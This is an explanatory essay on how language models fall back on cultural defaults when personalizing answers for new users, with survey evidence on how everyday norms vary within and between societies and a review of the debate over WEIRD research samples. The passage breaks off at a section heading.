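# Cultural defaults in pretrained models used for personalization

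## What is a cultural default, and when does it matter for personalization?

A cultural default is what a language model says or does on a matter of custom when a request doesn't indicate who the user is or which society they live in. Developers first train language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, on a very large body of text. The resulting pretrained model carries assumptions about how people eat, greet, host and apologise before anyone uses it. Personalization means adapting a system's behaviour to one person, using facts they have stated, choices they have made or conversations they have had. During the cold start, when a system has little or no data about a user, it can barely personalize its answers and relies on the default instead.

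Suppose someone opens a new account and asks a model for a note to leave out for friends who are staying the weekend. The note needs the wifi password, the trick with the back-door key, and something about the coffee machine. The request doesn't mention shoes, but the model has to either include or omit a line asking guests to take them off, and neither option is neutral. A host in Ohio would probably not miss the line. A host in Toronto, where guests normally take their shoes off without being told, wouldn't need it for Canadian friends but might well want it for friends from Ohio.

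*The Culture Within* (Arif, Danisman and colleagues, 2026) tested three fairly small models on 9,261 everyday scenarios, built from an online reference work that describes customs in 75 countries. In one scenario, a guest hands the host a wrapped present at a birthday party. The documented custom in Indonesia is for the host to set it aside and open it later. When the prompt named no country, the models' free-form advice matched the documented custom in 40 to 52 percent of cases. Many of the misses were omissions, and between 17 and 27 percent of all answers left the custom out or offered it as one option among several. For example, a note to guests might not mention taking off their shoes in a country where that is the custom.

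Suppose the user's profile says "Canada". This is a country label, an instruction or profile entry that tells the model where the user comes from. In the same test, naming the country raised the share of matching answers to between 58 and 75 percent, which left 25 to 42 percent that still didn't match.

Suppose, finally, that the user has had ten earlier conversations with the system. In one, about storage for a narrow hallway, they mentioned buying a slipper rack for visitors. That remark settles the question, but the system may not find it. Many assistants search old conversations for topics similar to the new request, and a chat about hallway storage doesn't much resemble a note about wifi. *LUCid* (Okite, Misra and colleagues, 2026) tested this problem with histories of 200 conversations. On 895 requests that depended on the user's age, location, religion or culture, a standard retrieval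 system placed a relevant conversation among its top five results less than 1 percent of the time. The best system tested managed about 3 percent. These figures are close to the worst case, because the relevant conversations were deliberately chosen to look unlike the request. Ten conversations are also few enough for a model to read in full, without retrieval.

The more likely problem is that none of the ten conversations touched on shoes, slippers or floors. The assistant may then have learned the user's job and favourite recipes, but the default still determines what it writes about shoes. Even with an old account, the assistant can still face a cold start on a particular question. Defaults matter most on questions where people differ but rarely have reason to tell an assistant what they do.

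### Where the assumptions come from

Language models pick up cultural defaults during pretraining, without an engineer writing them as rules. Pretraining consists largely of predicting the next word across an enormous quantity of text that people wrote for other people. If most notes to house guests in that text don't mention shoes, the model is more likely to write one that doesn't mention them either. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) uses an old puzzle from AI safety to illustrate how learning such assumptions can be useful. A cleaning robot should throw away stray candy wrappers but put stray cellphones aside, and researchers once expected to have to spell out that common sense by hand. A model that has learned to imitate human writing already has it. It also learns parochial assumptions the same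 way, such as that a note to guests needn't mention shoes. Post-training, the later stage that shapes a model into an assistant, often with people's ratings of its answers, can then shift these assumptions.

Defaults of this kind also affect answers about public rules and services, not just etiquette. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (2026) describes an audit in which researchers asked chatbots short questions about topics such as unemployment insurance without naming a country. The jurisdiction in the answers tended to follow the language of the question. Someone living in Germany who asks in English can therefore get another country's rules, with no sign that the answer assumes a location.

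In statistics, a prior is what a system assumes about a user's preferences before observing any of them. An observation is any evidence that arrives afterwards, such as a choice, a stated fact, or a line the user deletes from a draft. The posterior is the prior updated with those observations. For the guest note, the prior might be a one in four chance that this host wants a line about shoes. The slipper rack raises that probability considerably, and it falls again if the user deletes the line from the finished note. The prior matters less as relevant observations accumulate, at a rate that depends on how many observations it counts for.

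A chat assistant usually doesn't perform this calculation explicitly, and its prior is whatever its training has made likely. Some systems do keep an explicit prior. In *Agentic-Priors*, Arcanjo, Li and Stein (2026) give a language model a short description of a traveller, for instance a woman aged 39 to 54 who commutes in Switzerland, and ask how many francs she would pay to save an hour. They turn the reply into a prior. The posterior equals this prior until she first chooses between train, car and a proposed high-speed line, and a separate statistical learner updates it after each choice.

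### What each method has to go on

The simplest way to personalize is with a written profile. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* describes custom instructions as direct guidance from the user about what ChatGPT should know and how it should respond. At cold start, a profile contains only what the user has typed, which may be nothing, and few people would think to include their views on footwear. Models also don't always follow a written statement. Arif and colleagues also gave their models a true statement of the relevant custom. When the custom differed from what the model would otherwise have advised, answers for countries outside the main English-speaking ones followed the custom 61 to 67 percent of the time. Adding the country's name raised this to around 90 percent, so a user who describes a habit without saying where they live can still get advice based on the default.

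Memory of past conversations requires less effort from the user. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) lists ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude among the commercial systems that now carry information from one session to the next. The first version of ChatGPT's memory, from 2024, relied on strong cues such as an instruction to remember a trip. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a background process has also drawn on the chat history since 2025, and the company wants it to pick up implicit preferences, so that someone who lives near San Francisco gets local suggestions. New users have no history to draw on. Anthropic's *Switch to Claude without starting over* offers a partial solution: users can copy what another assistant has stored about them into Claude's memory. This shortens the cold start for people switching assistants, but it doesn't help first-time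 users or supply preferences that the old assistant never recorded.

A third approach fits a model of the user's preferences, usually from their choices, and uses it to rank the options. Recommendation systems work this way, as does the travel learner above. The designers need a prior before the user has made any choices. They can start with an uninformed prior, which doesn't favor any particular preferences. They can fit a prior to other people's choices on the same task, if anyone has collected them. Or they can have a language model estimate the user's preferences, as Arcanjo and colleagues do. The learner then starts from the pretrained model's assumptions about people, including any cultural skew in them.

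Fine-tuning is the most extensive form of personalization because it changes the model itself. *PRIME* (2025) reviews methods that train a small add-on, called an adapter, on one user's history. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) warns that such training needs substantial user data, in domains where data is often scarce, and risks fitting an individual's quirks too closely. A new user has no history to train on, so they get the general model with its defaults unchanged until they build one up.

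### Practice, approval and preference

Whether the shoe line belongs in the note depends on different kinds of facts that are easy to confuse. A descriptive norm is what people in a group commonly do, and an injunctive norm is what they approve of. *Cultural influences on the effects of social norm appeals* takes this distinction from the psychologist Robert Cialdini and colleagues. The two norms can differ. Many people think organ donation is noble, as *Behavioral contagion on social media* points out, but far fewer register as donors. A preference belongs to one person, who may care very little about what the group does or approves of.

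American shoe habits illustrate the differences among these. CBS News' *Most Americans are "shoes off" at home* reports a May 2023 survey of 1,181 adults in which nearly two in three said they took their shoes off at home. Most did not ask guests to do the same, even among those who went shoeless themselves, but nearly everyone said they would find the request reasonable if a host made it. National Geographic, citing a CBS/YouGov survey, reports that 63 percent take their own shoes off and 24 percent ask guests to. When YouGov asked 1,000 adults what they would like their own guests to do, 59 percent said whatever the guest finds comfortable, 24 percent preferred shoes off and 17 percent preferred them on.

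An assistant would include the shoe line if it went by what Americans do in their own homes, but not if it went by what they ask of guests. The answers about approval suggest that an unnecessary shoe line would offend hardly anyone, while omitting a needed one could leave the host with a ruined carpet, so a cautious assistant might include it even though most hosts would not have. All three readings of American norms are accurate, so a model can have correct information about a society and still use the wrong piece of it.

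The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) argues that a norm is more than a regularity in behaviour or a belief about what is right. Norms also depend on shared expectations. Brushing your teeth in the morning isn't a social norm, because although nearly everyone does it, they would do so whatever they expected of their neighbours. The expectations behind a norm can also be mistaken. In one study, all the landlords said they would rent to an unmarried couple, but they guessed that only half of other landlords would. A model that learns from what people write about each other could learn these mistaken expectations instead of what people actually do.

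The everyday norms discussed here are shared judgments of how appropriate an ordinary behaviour is in an ordinary situation, such as eating in a library or wearing shoes in someone's hall. Leibo and colleagues argue that norms govern what is appropriate between strangers, whereas among friends and family the particular history of the people involved matters more. The guests in the example are friends, so even perfect knowledge of Canadian custom would not reveal that one of them has a bad back and always keeps his shoes on.

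### Country as a stand-in for culture

Researchers and developers use country as a proxy for culture because it is easy to get. Surveys and reference works group people by country, and it fits in a single profile field. It is also informative, as the gains in the gift-and-guest scenarios indicate. But Arif and colleagues concede that treating country as the unit of culture misses variation across regions, generations and communities.

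A country label can hide differences in custom within the country, such as whether guests take off their shoes. People in Hawaii and Alaska generally expect visitors to do so, while much of the mainland has no such tradition. CBS News found that nearly half of American adults under 30 ask guests to remove their shoes, compared with very few of those aged 45 and over. For a 26-year-old in Honolulu, the label "United States" therefore points to the wrong custom. In Australia, the custom often depends on a family's origins, which the label "Australia" omits. The evidence behind a label can also be uneven, because psychologists drew most of their samples from Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic (WEIRD) populations.

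### Wrong for whom?

Because people within a society differ, any default will be wrong for some users. Suppose that, among 1,000 American hosts, the 24 percent who ask guests to remove their shoes want an assistant to include a line making that request. An assistant that always omits the line will be wrong for 240 hosts. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that models that can describe how answers vary across a population fail to reproduce that variation when they answer. Reproducing it here would cause more errors. An assistant that included the line for a random 24 percent of hosts would be wrong for about 365, since it would often omit the line for hosts who wanted it and include it for hosts who didn't. With no information about the individual, the most common answer is the best single guess. Its drawback is that the errors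 all affect the same minority, whom the assistant can serve only by asking them or using some personal data.

A default can also be wrong for most people in a society. If the assistant tells visitors to a home in Turkey to keep their shoes on, it goes against a custom that most hosts there share. Each new Turkish user then has to correct the same mistake. With better information about the society, the assistant could avoid the mistake for most of them before learning anything about them individually.

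Some defaults may match nobody. *A Theory of Response Sampling in LLMs* (2024) presents evidence that models' answers drift from what is statistically likely towards an ideal. Asked how hosts deal with shoes, a model with that drift might describe a host who offers every guest clean slippers in the right size, which few hosts do. A default that blends different customs may also match nobody. For example, some households insist that guests take their shoes off and others don't care, so a tentative request may suit neither. These errors are hard to catch by finding the country a model most resembles, because some country is always the closest, even when it is very different from the model.

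## How much do everyday practices differ between societies, and within them?

How often a cultural default misleads people depends on how much societies differ. Until recently, this was hard to judge for everyday conduct, because the large international surveys mostly ask about contested moral issues such as abortion and homosexuality, and seldom about ordinary behavior such as eating on a bus. Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues (2025) report probably the largest survey of such behavior, the Global Study of Everyday Norms, in *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*.

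### A survey of 150 small situations

Between July 2023 and May 2024, 25,422 people in 90 societies rated how appropriate everyday behaviours are in different situations. The researchers chose 15 behaviours, including talking, eating, crying, cursing, flirting and listening to music on headphones, and 10 situations, including a funeral, a job interview, a bus and a party. They combined these into 150 scenarios, such as singing on a bus. Each participant rated a random selection of scenarios on a six-point scale from extremely inappropriate to extremely appropriate, which the researchers converted to a scale from −2.5 to +2.5. A society's norm for a scenario is the average of its ratings, typically from about 54 people. The study measured what participants consider appropriate and did not record how they actually behave.

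The samples are the study's main weakness. Local collaborators recruited whoever they could reach by email, on social media or through survey companies. Students made up 55 percent of participants and non-students 23.5 percent, with no record for the rest, and the average age was 27. However, the samples' national averages correlate with those from representative surveys at 0.81 for religious belief and 0.72 for acceptance of divorce, abortion and homosexuality. That is good evidence about broad values but only indirect evidence about everyday norms, such as those on eating in a library. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) reused the data to test language models in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*. They found that, in 54 societies, the averages for students alone correlated at 0.98 with those for all participants. This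 is weaker support than it looks because students made up most of the full sample.

To satisfy local ethics reviewers, the survey's collaborators in Saudi Arabia dropped the questions about kissing, and those in Kuwait dropped the questions about kissing and flirting. Ratings there might well have differed sharply from the rest, so the survey probably understates how much views of these two behaviours differ between countries.

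### Agreement about what is worse

People in very different places rank the 150 scenarios by appropriateness in much the same order. For example, people all over the world consider headphones inappropriate at a funeral and fine on the street, according to Mälardalen University's *Global study reveals similarities and differences between everyday norms* (2025). In *How we Mapped the Unwritten Rules of Human Behavior Across 90 Societies*, an account for general readers, the researchers say they were surprised that ratings of different behaviours within one society varied much more than ratings of the same behaviour across societies. They write that people in urban Australia typically reject the same behaviours as people in rural Bangladesh. Because the samples include so many students, the claim about rural Bangladesh deserves some caution.

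Eriksson, Strimling and Vartanova (2023), in *Appropriateness ratings of everyday behaviors in the United States*, had Americans rate how appropriate 37 behaviours were in a range of common situations, on a scale from 0 to 9. Averaged over the situations, fighting scored 0.71, shouting 2.83, eating 5.95 and talking 7.06. Differences between societies would have to be very large to reverse this order.

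People also largely agree on what is objectionable about a behaviour. The Global Study asked some participants what someone who disapproved of a behaviour would mainly object to, with three main options: that it is vulgar, inconsiderate or lacking in sense. Kissing in a job interview strikes people as vulgar, laughing out loud in a library as inconsiderate, and reading a newspaper at the movies as senseless. When the researchers split the societies into a more and a less individualistic half, the halves' answers across the 150 scenarios correlated at 0.96 for vulgarity, 0.92 for inconsiderateness and 0.88 for lack of sense.

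### What explains the differences that remain

Even if people everywhere see the same faults in a behaviour, societies can differ in how much weight they give each fault. Eriksson and colleagues base their explanation on moral foundations theory, which separates concerns that protect individuals (care, fairness and liberty) from concerns that hold groups together (loyalty, authority and purity). They measured which kind each society gives priority by posing nine dilemmas, such as whether it is better to cause someone pain or to be disloyal to one's kin. Scores ran from −1.9 in Ethiopia, where group concerns weighed most, to 1.3 in Sweden.

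Each additional point on this measure went with ratings 0.28 points more permissive. The model therefore predicts that Swedes will rate a typical scenario about 0.9 points more permissively than Ethiopians, on a scale spanning 5 points. This gap is noticeable, but it is between the two societies at the extremes. Societies that put the individual first were especially tolerant of vulgar behaviour but judged inconsiderate behaviour more harshly. They also judged behaviour that lacks sense more harshly, apparently because people there rely more on the intuition that unusual behaviour is wrong. The effect for behaviour that lacks sense nearly disappeared once the researchers accounted for how common participants thought each behaviour was.

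An earlier survey of 6,823 people in 33 nations, led by the psychologist Michele Gelfand, separated "tight" cultures, with strong norms and little tolerance for deviance, from "loose" ones (Catt, 2011). The newer data partly fit this distinction, since some societies are stricter overall. But the societies that are stricter about talking at the movies tend to be more relaxed about laughing in the park, so an assistant that assumed a strict country was strict about everything would sometimes expect stricter norms where they are in fact more relaxed. Overall strictness is still the largest effect, more than twice as strong in standardised terms as any effect tied to a particular complaint. The nine dilemmas also did not work identically everywhere, which makes small differences between two countries' scores hard to interpret.

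In a follow-up, *Same flavours, different taste buds*, Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues (2026) report that a model of this kind predicts 88 percent of the variance in norms across the 150 scenarios and 90 societies. Most of that variance is between scenarios, such as shouting at a funeral and eating in a park, and explaining it takes little theory of culture. The model also predicts averages, in which disagreements among individuals cancel out.

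### Twenty years of small changes

Gelfand's team collected their ratings between 2000 and 2003, and the Global Study repeated 12 of the behaviours in the same 10 situations. In the 22 societies of the main comparison, the scenarios ranked in almost the same order as before. The general move towards permissiveness described in the paper's title was 0.03 points, but individual behaviours changed more. Acceptance of crying rose the most, by 0.56 points on average, and it rose in every society. Acceptance also rose for headphones (0.48 points), eating (0.28) and reading a newspaper (0.20). It fell for flirting (0.34) and arguing (0.31), in more than four out of five societies.

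The theory did less well on vulgar behaviour, which should have become more acceptable if societies are becoming more individualistic. Instead, people had become slightly stricter about it. The researchers suggest that people may now treat causing offence as a kind of harm. That may be right, but they proposed it after seeing the result, and if purity concerns can be reclassified as harm when needed, the theory could fit a change in either direction. The two surveys also questioned different people, so some of these small shifts may reflect who took part. The stability helps models trained on decades of text, because writing from 2003 would still be a fair guide to most of these norms, though not to those about headphones.

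### Customs that such a survey leaves out

The kind of behaviour the survey covers makes agreement more likely. In their American study, Eriksson and colleagues define an everyday behaviour as something most people could do almost anywhere. They argue that people object to many such behaviours because they are loud, aggressive or take up space, which bothers bystanders in any society. They contrast this with food taboos, where people in one society avoid foods that people in another enjoy.

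Taking off your shoes at the door and waiting until guests have gone to open a present look more like food taboos. The Global Study contains nothing like these customs, which would not fit easily into a grid of behaviours that people can perform on a bus, at a funeral or in a library. The study is strong evidence that people share a sense of how to behave in public, but it provides much less evidence about household customs, where a local convention can settle the matter either way without inconveniencing anyone.

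Researchers often measure how close people like to stand to each other by showing them two figures on a line and asking them to mark how near another person could come before they felt uncomfortable. *Do Islanders Have a More Reactive Behavioral Immune System?* reports that 614 people in Croatia, surveyed before the COVID-19 pandemic, preferred an average of 109 centimetres from a stranger, 90 from an acquaintance and 76 from someone close. The standard deviation for strangers, a measure of how far individuals typically fall from the average, was 29 centimetres. If preferences follow a bell curve, about a third of Croatians prefer a distance from strangers of less than 80 centimetres or more than 138.

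The relationship alone therefore changes the average distance by 33 centimetres, and two Croatians can easily differ by as much. Culture affects distance, but *National Preferred Interpersonal Distance Curbs the Spread of COVID-19* also lists gender, age, status and attitude towards the other person as influences. *Cultural and relational factors in interpersonal distance regulation* describes research that links how comfortable people are with closeness to their early experience of their caregivers. All of these vary within every country. Someone designing a robot that approaches people would learn something from a national average, but the robot would still have to check whether the person in front of it steps back.

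### How much of the variation lies between countries?

Everyday norms can be compared the same way, using people's ratings of a single scenario, such as singing on a bus. Part of the variance in the ratings comes from differences between the societies' averages, and the rest comes from disagreement among people in the same society. The share between societies is 0 percent if every society has the same average, and 100 percent if people in each society agree completely but the societies differ. The share is close to 100 percent for which side of the road people drive on.

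The published figures for the Global Study allow a rough estimate of the share of variance that lies between societies. If *B* is the true variance between societies and *W* is the variance among people within a society, an average of *n* people contains random error with a variance of *W*/*n*. In their test of language models, Eriksson and colleagues calculate that this error makes up about a fifth of the variance in the surveyed averages. Real differences make up the other four fifths, so *B* is about four times *W*/*n*. With the typical 54 raters, *B* is about 0.07 times *W*, and the share between societies, *B*/(*B* + *W*), is about 7 percent. Small samples contribute disproportionately to the error, so a lower *n* is more realistic. With 35 raters, the share would be 10 percent.

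That is probably too low, because *W* includes careless answers as well as real disagreement. Only 15,599 of the 25,422 participants passed the attention check, and pass rates varied widely between societies. A comparison with other raters suggests how much this could matter. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (2025) uses ratings by 555 Americans from an online panel, with about 40 ratings per scenario on a scale from 0 to 9. The median standard error of 0.32 implies that an individual's rating is typically about 2 points from the average, or 22 percent of the scale's length. The true averages of the 90 societies typically differ from their common mean by about half a point on the five-point scale, or a little over 10 percent of its length. Together, these figures give a share of 15 to 20 percent. This is only a rough check, because the scales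 and scenarios differ.

A reasonable reading is that between 7 and 20 percent of the variation in how people judge a given everyday behaviour lies between societies. Knowing someone's society therefore reduces the typical error in guessing their rating by only about 4 percent at the low end of that range and 11 percent at the high end. Suppose one society is more permissive than average about singing on buses and another is stricter, each by one standard deviation of the society averages. If 10 percent of the variation lies between societies, a random person from the permissive society would be more accepting than a random person from the strict one only about two times in three.

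This is compatible with a point that In-Mind, a psychology magazine, made about the earlier 33-nation survey: people within each country largely agreed about what is appropriate where. Two neighbours can agree that shouting at a funeral is far worse than talking in a park and still disagree about whether singing on a bus is mildly annoying or pleasant. Because they rank the behaviours in the same order, an assistant that knows the order will avoid most blunders with either of them. Knowing their country won't help it with the ratings on which they differ.

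### When a person's society is a good guide

The average share also hides large differences between questions. In the American ratings, the standard errors ranged from 0.04 to 0.53, so people were close to unanimous about some scenarios and deeply split over others. A country label adds little where people everywhere agree, as they do about headphones at a funeral, or where every society is split. It is most informative when people within each society mostly do the same thing, but what they do differs between societies.

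Removing shoes can come close to this. As the first section mentioned, 24 percent of Americans ask guests to take their shoes off. Suppose that 90 percent of hosts do in a second country, and that an assistant serves equal numbers of hosts from both. Without information about where a host lives, its best policy is to include the shoe line for everyone, which is right for 57 percent of them. With that information, it can include the line only for hosts in the second country, which is right for 83 percent. In this example, about 44 percent of the variation lies between the two countries, several times the share for a typical scenario in the Global Study.

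So a developer can't give a user's country the same weight for every custom. When people in a society largely share a custom, as with shoes in some countries, the assistant can base much of its guess on the country before the user has said anything. The country should only slightly change its guess about whether a particular user minds singing on the bus, and a few remarks from the user may soon be more informative. Small differences between averages still matter to someone who writes one default for a whole country, because an error of half a point shifts the answer in the same direction for everybody there.

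## What did the debate over WEIRD samples establish?

Psychologists drew general conclusions about people from studies of a few societies. Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan (2010), in *The weirdest people in the world?*, argued that these societies, which they labelled WEIRD, are often among the least typical researchers could have picked. A model trained mostly on text from the same societies might go wrong in a similar way.

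### Who took part in the research

The main figures came from the psychologist Jeffrey Arnett, who reviewed the 2003 to 2007 issues of leading journals in six branches of psychology. He found that 68 percent of subjects came from the United States and 96 percent from Western industrialized countries, which held about 12 percent of the world's population. In the leading journal of social psychology, two thirds of the American samples consisted entirely of undergraduates taking psychology courses. Articles commonly reported only the subjects' age and gender, but presented their findings as true of people in general.

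Henrich and colleagues saw little sign of improvement. In research on prejudice, the share of studies that relied only on students had risen from 83 to 92 percent over two decades. Some later projects have reached many more countries, but that doesn't by itself add older or less educated people. More than half of the participants in the survey of everyday norms in 90 societies were students.

A narrow sample can still give the right answer about humanity if the trait hardly varies between populations, or roughly the right answer if the sampled group is near the middle of the human range. Henrich and colleagues argued that psychologists had rarely checked whether the traits they studied varied between populations, and that WEIRD subjects were often not near the middle of that range.

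### Sharing money with a stranger

In the Dictator Game, one player receives some money and decides how much to give an anonymous second player, who cannot refuse. In the Ultimatum Game, the second player can refuse the offer, and then neither gets anything. Players in industrialized countries, mostly students, typically offer 40 to 50 percent in the Ultimatum Game and often refuse offers below 30 percent. By the mid-1990s, some researchers took such results as evidence of evolved motives that all people share.

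Henrich and other fieldworkers then took the games to small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers. In the Dictator Game, American adults gave nearly twice as much as the Hadza, who forage in Tanzania, or the Tsimane of the Bolivian Amazon. People made higher offers in societies that were more involved in markets, and in those with more followers of a world religion. In about half of the societies, some people refused offers above 50 percent, which students in the usual experiments almost never do. Henrich and colleagues suggest that the behavior researchers had taken for human nature reflects a particular set of norms for dealing with money and strangers, which developed alongside markets.

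In a commentary on Henrich and colleagues, Nicolas Baumard and Dan Sperber suggested that players might share a sense of fairness but understand the game differently. Nobody tells the players whose money it is, so the Lamalera, who hunt collectively, may see it as jointly owned, while the Tsimane, who mostly farm alone, may see it as their own. Henrich and colleagues replied that a second round of experiments had used clearer instructions, tests of understanding and interviews afterwards, with little effect on the results. This is a better answer to the objection that players were confused than to the objection that they had different ideas about who owned the money. Whichever explanation is correct, an assistant advising people on how to split a restaurant bill would need to know what they consider fair in that situation.

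The results for American students complicate the argument, because students are the usual research subjects and they were not the extreme group in the Dictator Game. First-year undergraduates gave 32 percent, while adults in Missouri who weren't students gave 47 percent. The students were closer to the Hadza and the Tsimane than to the other Americans, though the WEIRD label covers both American groups.

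### Two lines of equal length

The article's other famous example is the Müller-Lyer illusion. Two lines have the same length, but one ends in ordinary arrowheads and the other in arrowheads that point inwards, with fins extending beyond the line. Most readers of psychology textbooks see the second line as longer. In the 1960s, Marshall Segall and colleagues reported that American undergraduates saw the lines as equal only when the one with ordinary arrowheads was about a fifth longer. San foragers in the Kalahari showed no measurable illusion. Segall's team suggested that people learn the illusion from the corners of carpentered rooms and buildings.

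Amir and Firestone (2025), in *Is visual perception WEIRD?*, argue that the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads make two equal lines look different in length, is almost certainly not a product of culture. Guppies raised in a transparent tank with gravel and plants learned to swim to the longer of two lines for food. When shown the illusion, they chose the line that looks longer to people. Blindfolded volunteers experience the illusion about as strongly when they trace raised lines with a finger as they do by sight. People born blind experience it after surgery gives them vision. In photographs of landscapes with hardly any human structures, shapes that resemble inward-pointing arrowheads tend to come from physically longer objects, and the tendency is no stronger in photographs that include buildings.

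The older cross-cultural evidence also conflicts. In 1905 the anthropologist W.H.R. Rivers reported that the Urális and Sholagas, who lived in the Indian jungle, experienced the illusion more strongly than English participants did, while the Todas, who were Indian pastoralists, experienced it less strongly.

Together, these findings are strong evidence that carpentered surroundings don't create the illusion. They are weaker evidence that surroundings have no effect on its size, because a bias that guppies share could still vary in strength among people. Newer experiments found large differences between city dwellers in Britain and the United States and villagers in Namibia in how they saw other figures, so the wider dispute about culture and vision continues. That dispute has little bearing on everyday norms. Amir and Firestone accept that societies shape food choices and religious commitments,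 and nobody has proposed that people have an innate rule about wearing shoes indoors.

### Are these societies really the odd ones out?

Will Bennis and Douglas Medin, in another of the 28 commentaries, agreed that psychologists relied too heavily on WEIRD samples but doubted that WEIRD people were especially unusual. They suspected that WEIRD people appear unusual because of how researchers choose their tests. If American psychologists studied humour by trying jokes on American students, kept the ones that got laughs, and then took those jokes abroad, the Americans would laugh most and look like outliers. Bennis and Medin argued that if Chinese rice farmers had founded psychology, the farmers would now look unusual.

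Henrich and colleagues answered that a society with the wealth and interest to pay for so much psychology might well be unusual. But they conceded that nobody could yet say whether WEIRD people would still stand out once researchers had studied what matters in other societies. Their review also couldn't establish how often WEIRD people are outliers, since it covered only traits that researchers had compared across enough populations. Despite this objection, there is still good reason not to assume that a WEIRD sample is typical, but the claim that it is the worst possible sample has much weaker support.

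The anthropologists Rita Astuti and Maurice Bloch objected to grouping "small-scale societies" together. They pointed out that these societies can differ from one another as much as they differ from WEIRD populations, as the money games showed. Treating them as one group makes the West look more exceptional than it is. The West isn't uniform either, and Henrich and colleagues devoted half of their comparisons to differences between Americans and other Westerners, and among Americans. For example, college-educated Americans reason about morality almost entirely in terms of individual rights and harm, while other Americans also appeal to community and divinity. A developer who replaces a "Western" default with a "non-Western" one would repeat the mistake Astuti and Bloch describe.

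Among other critics, David Danks and David Rose proposed that people everywhere learn in much the same way, and differ in what they learn because their surroundings differ. Henrich and colleagues doubted that how people learn can be separated so cleanly from what they learn. Moken children, who gather food from the sea floor off the coast of Burma, see more than twice as sharply under water as European children, apparently because they have learned to narrow their pupils. Both accounts imply that people learn customs locally. Hosts everywhere may want their guests to feel welcome, for example, but they learn from those around them whether this involves taking off shoes.

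*Many Labs 2* (2018) provides the most direct evidence that psychological results can hold across cultures. Klein, Vianello, O'Donnell and many collaborators repeated 28 published studies with 15,305 participants in 125 samples from 36 countries and territories. Fifteen of the original findings replicated. The size of an effect depended more on which effect was studied than on who took part, and results differed little between WEIRD and less WEIRD cultures.

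Researchers therefore shouldn't assume that a finding holds only in the country where it was made. However, nearly half of the findings retested in *Many Labs 2* failed to replicate, and an effect that doesn't exist can't vary from place to place. Two countries can also show the same effect while differing in how common the behavior is. Suppose that mentioning a new carpet raises the share of hosts who ask guests to remove their shoes from 24 to 29 percent in the United States and from 90 to 95 percent in another country. A study of the carpet's effect would find a rise of 5 percentage points in both countries and so no cultural difference, but an assistant writing the note needs to know how common the request already is in each country.

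### A distance instead of two camps

Muthukrishna, Bell and colleagues (2020) measure how far apart societies are culturally, instead of dividing the world into WEIRD societies and the rest. They apply the fixation index, a statistic from evolutionary biology, to the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about their beliefs and values. Geneticists use the index to compare how common the variants of a gene are in different populations. The paper treats the possible answers to a survey question as if they were those variants.

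The index is the share of variation that lies between groups, the measure the previous section used for everyday norms. Suppose a share *p* of people in one society and a share *q* in another answer yes to a question, and the two societies count equally. If *m* is the average of *p* and *q*, the index is ((*p* − *q*)²/4) / (*m*(1 − *m*)). For the previous section's two countries, where 24 and 90 percent of hosts ask guests to take off their shoes, the index is 0.44. If the share in the second country were 34 percent, it would be about 0.01. Combining many questions gives an overall distance between two societies.

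Muthukrishna and colleagues give cultural distances from the United States, because American samples dominate psychology, and from China, then the most populous country. The second set is useful because two societies equally distant from the United States may not resemble each other. One might differ from it mainly on religion and the other mainly on trust in strangers.

A scale of cultural distance is more informative than the label WEIRD, but how well it predicts a particular custom depends on the questions used to build it. Canada and the United States are both WEIRD, and the distance between them would probably be small if it were based on values, but they differ on whether guests take off their shoes without being told. A developer could use the distance to decide where to test an assistant first, but would need evidence about the custom itself to decide what the assistant should write.

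### Training text as a sample

The error from a narrow sample is easy to calculate in a simple case. Let *a* be the average of some trait in the Western countries that supplied 96 percent of Arnett's subjects, and *b* the average everywhere else. A study with his mix of subjects would estimate the world average as 0.96*a* + 0.04*b*. The true average is 0.12*a* + 0.88*b*, because those Western countries hold 12 percent of the world's population. The error is the difference, 0.84(*a* − *b*).

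If the trait is equally common in the two groups, *a* equals *b* and the error is zero, however lopsided the sample. Headphones at a funeral are roughly such a case. But suppose 24 percent of hosts in the Western countries ask guests to remove their shoes and 90 percent of hosts elsewhere do. The study's estimate for the world would be 27 percent, while the true figure would be 82 percent.

Like a study's sample, training text overrepresents some societies. But a language model doesn't have to reduce its text to one average, because it learns which words tend to follow which contexts. Even if only 4 percent of the notes to guests in its training text came from societies where hosts ask for shoes off, the model could learn to include the request when the surrounding text mentions Ankara and leave it out when it mentions Ohio. Someone who had only the study's average of 27 percent could not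 work out the separate figures of 24 and 90 percent.

However, when the user's prompt gives no hint of where they live, the mix of training text matters again, and the result can be worse than a biased average. An estimate that 27 percent of hosts make the request at least shows that some do, but an assistant that always writes the most likely version of the note would leave the request out every time.

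The test by Arif and colleagues in the first section suggests that models have both problems. Naming the country made more answers match the local custom, so the models knew some customs that they didn't use by default. They may never have learned the customs they still got wrong, or they may have known them but needed more than the country's name to use them.

Text also differs from a survey because its writers may be describing a society other than their own. People in a country where everyone takes their shoes off at home have little reason to write about it, while a foreign visitor may describe it in a travel guide. A model could therefore learn a society's customs largely from outsiders, including what they misunderstood. Astuti and Bloch raised a related concern that experimental questions framed in one society can produce misleading answers in another.

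The people who rate a model's answers during post-training are also a sample, and here the comparison with psychology's subject pools can be closer. Suppose developers combine all the ratings of a note into one score without recording where each rater lives. If most raters find a request about shoes fussy, the model learns to leave it out for everyone, and the raters who would have wanted it have no more influence than the 4 percent in the study.

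## Whose norms does a model express when no society is named?

If training text and human raters overrepresent some societies, a model's default answers may resemble what people in those societies say. Researchers test this by giving models, without naming a country, questions that people in many countries have answered, and checking which country's answers are closest to the model's. Early tests covered broad values, such as attitudes to religion and authority, because large international surveys of these already existed.

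### Placing a model among the world's values

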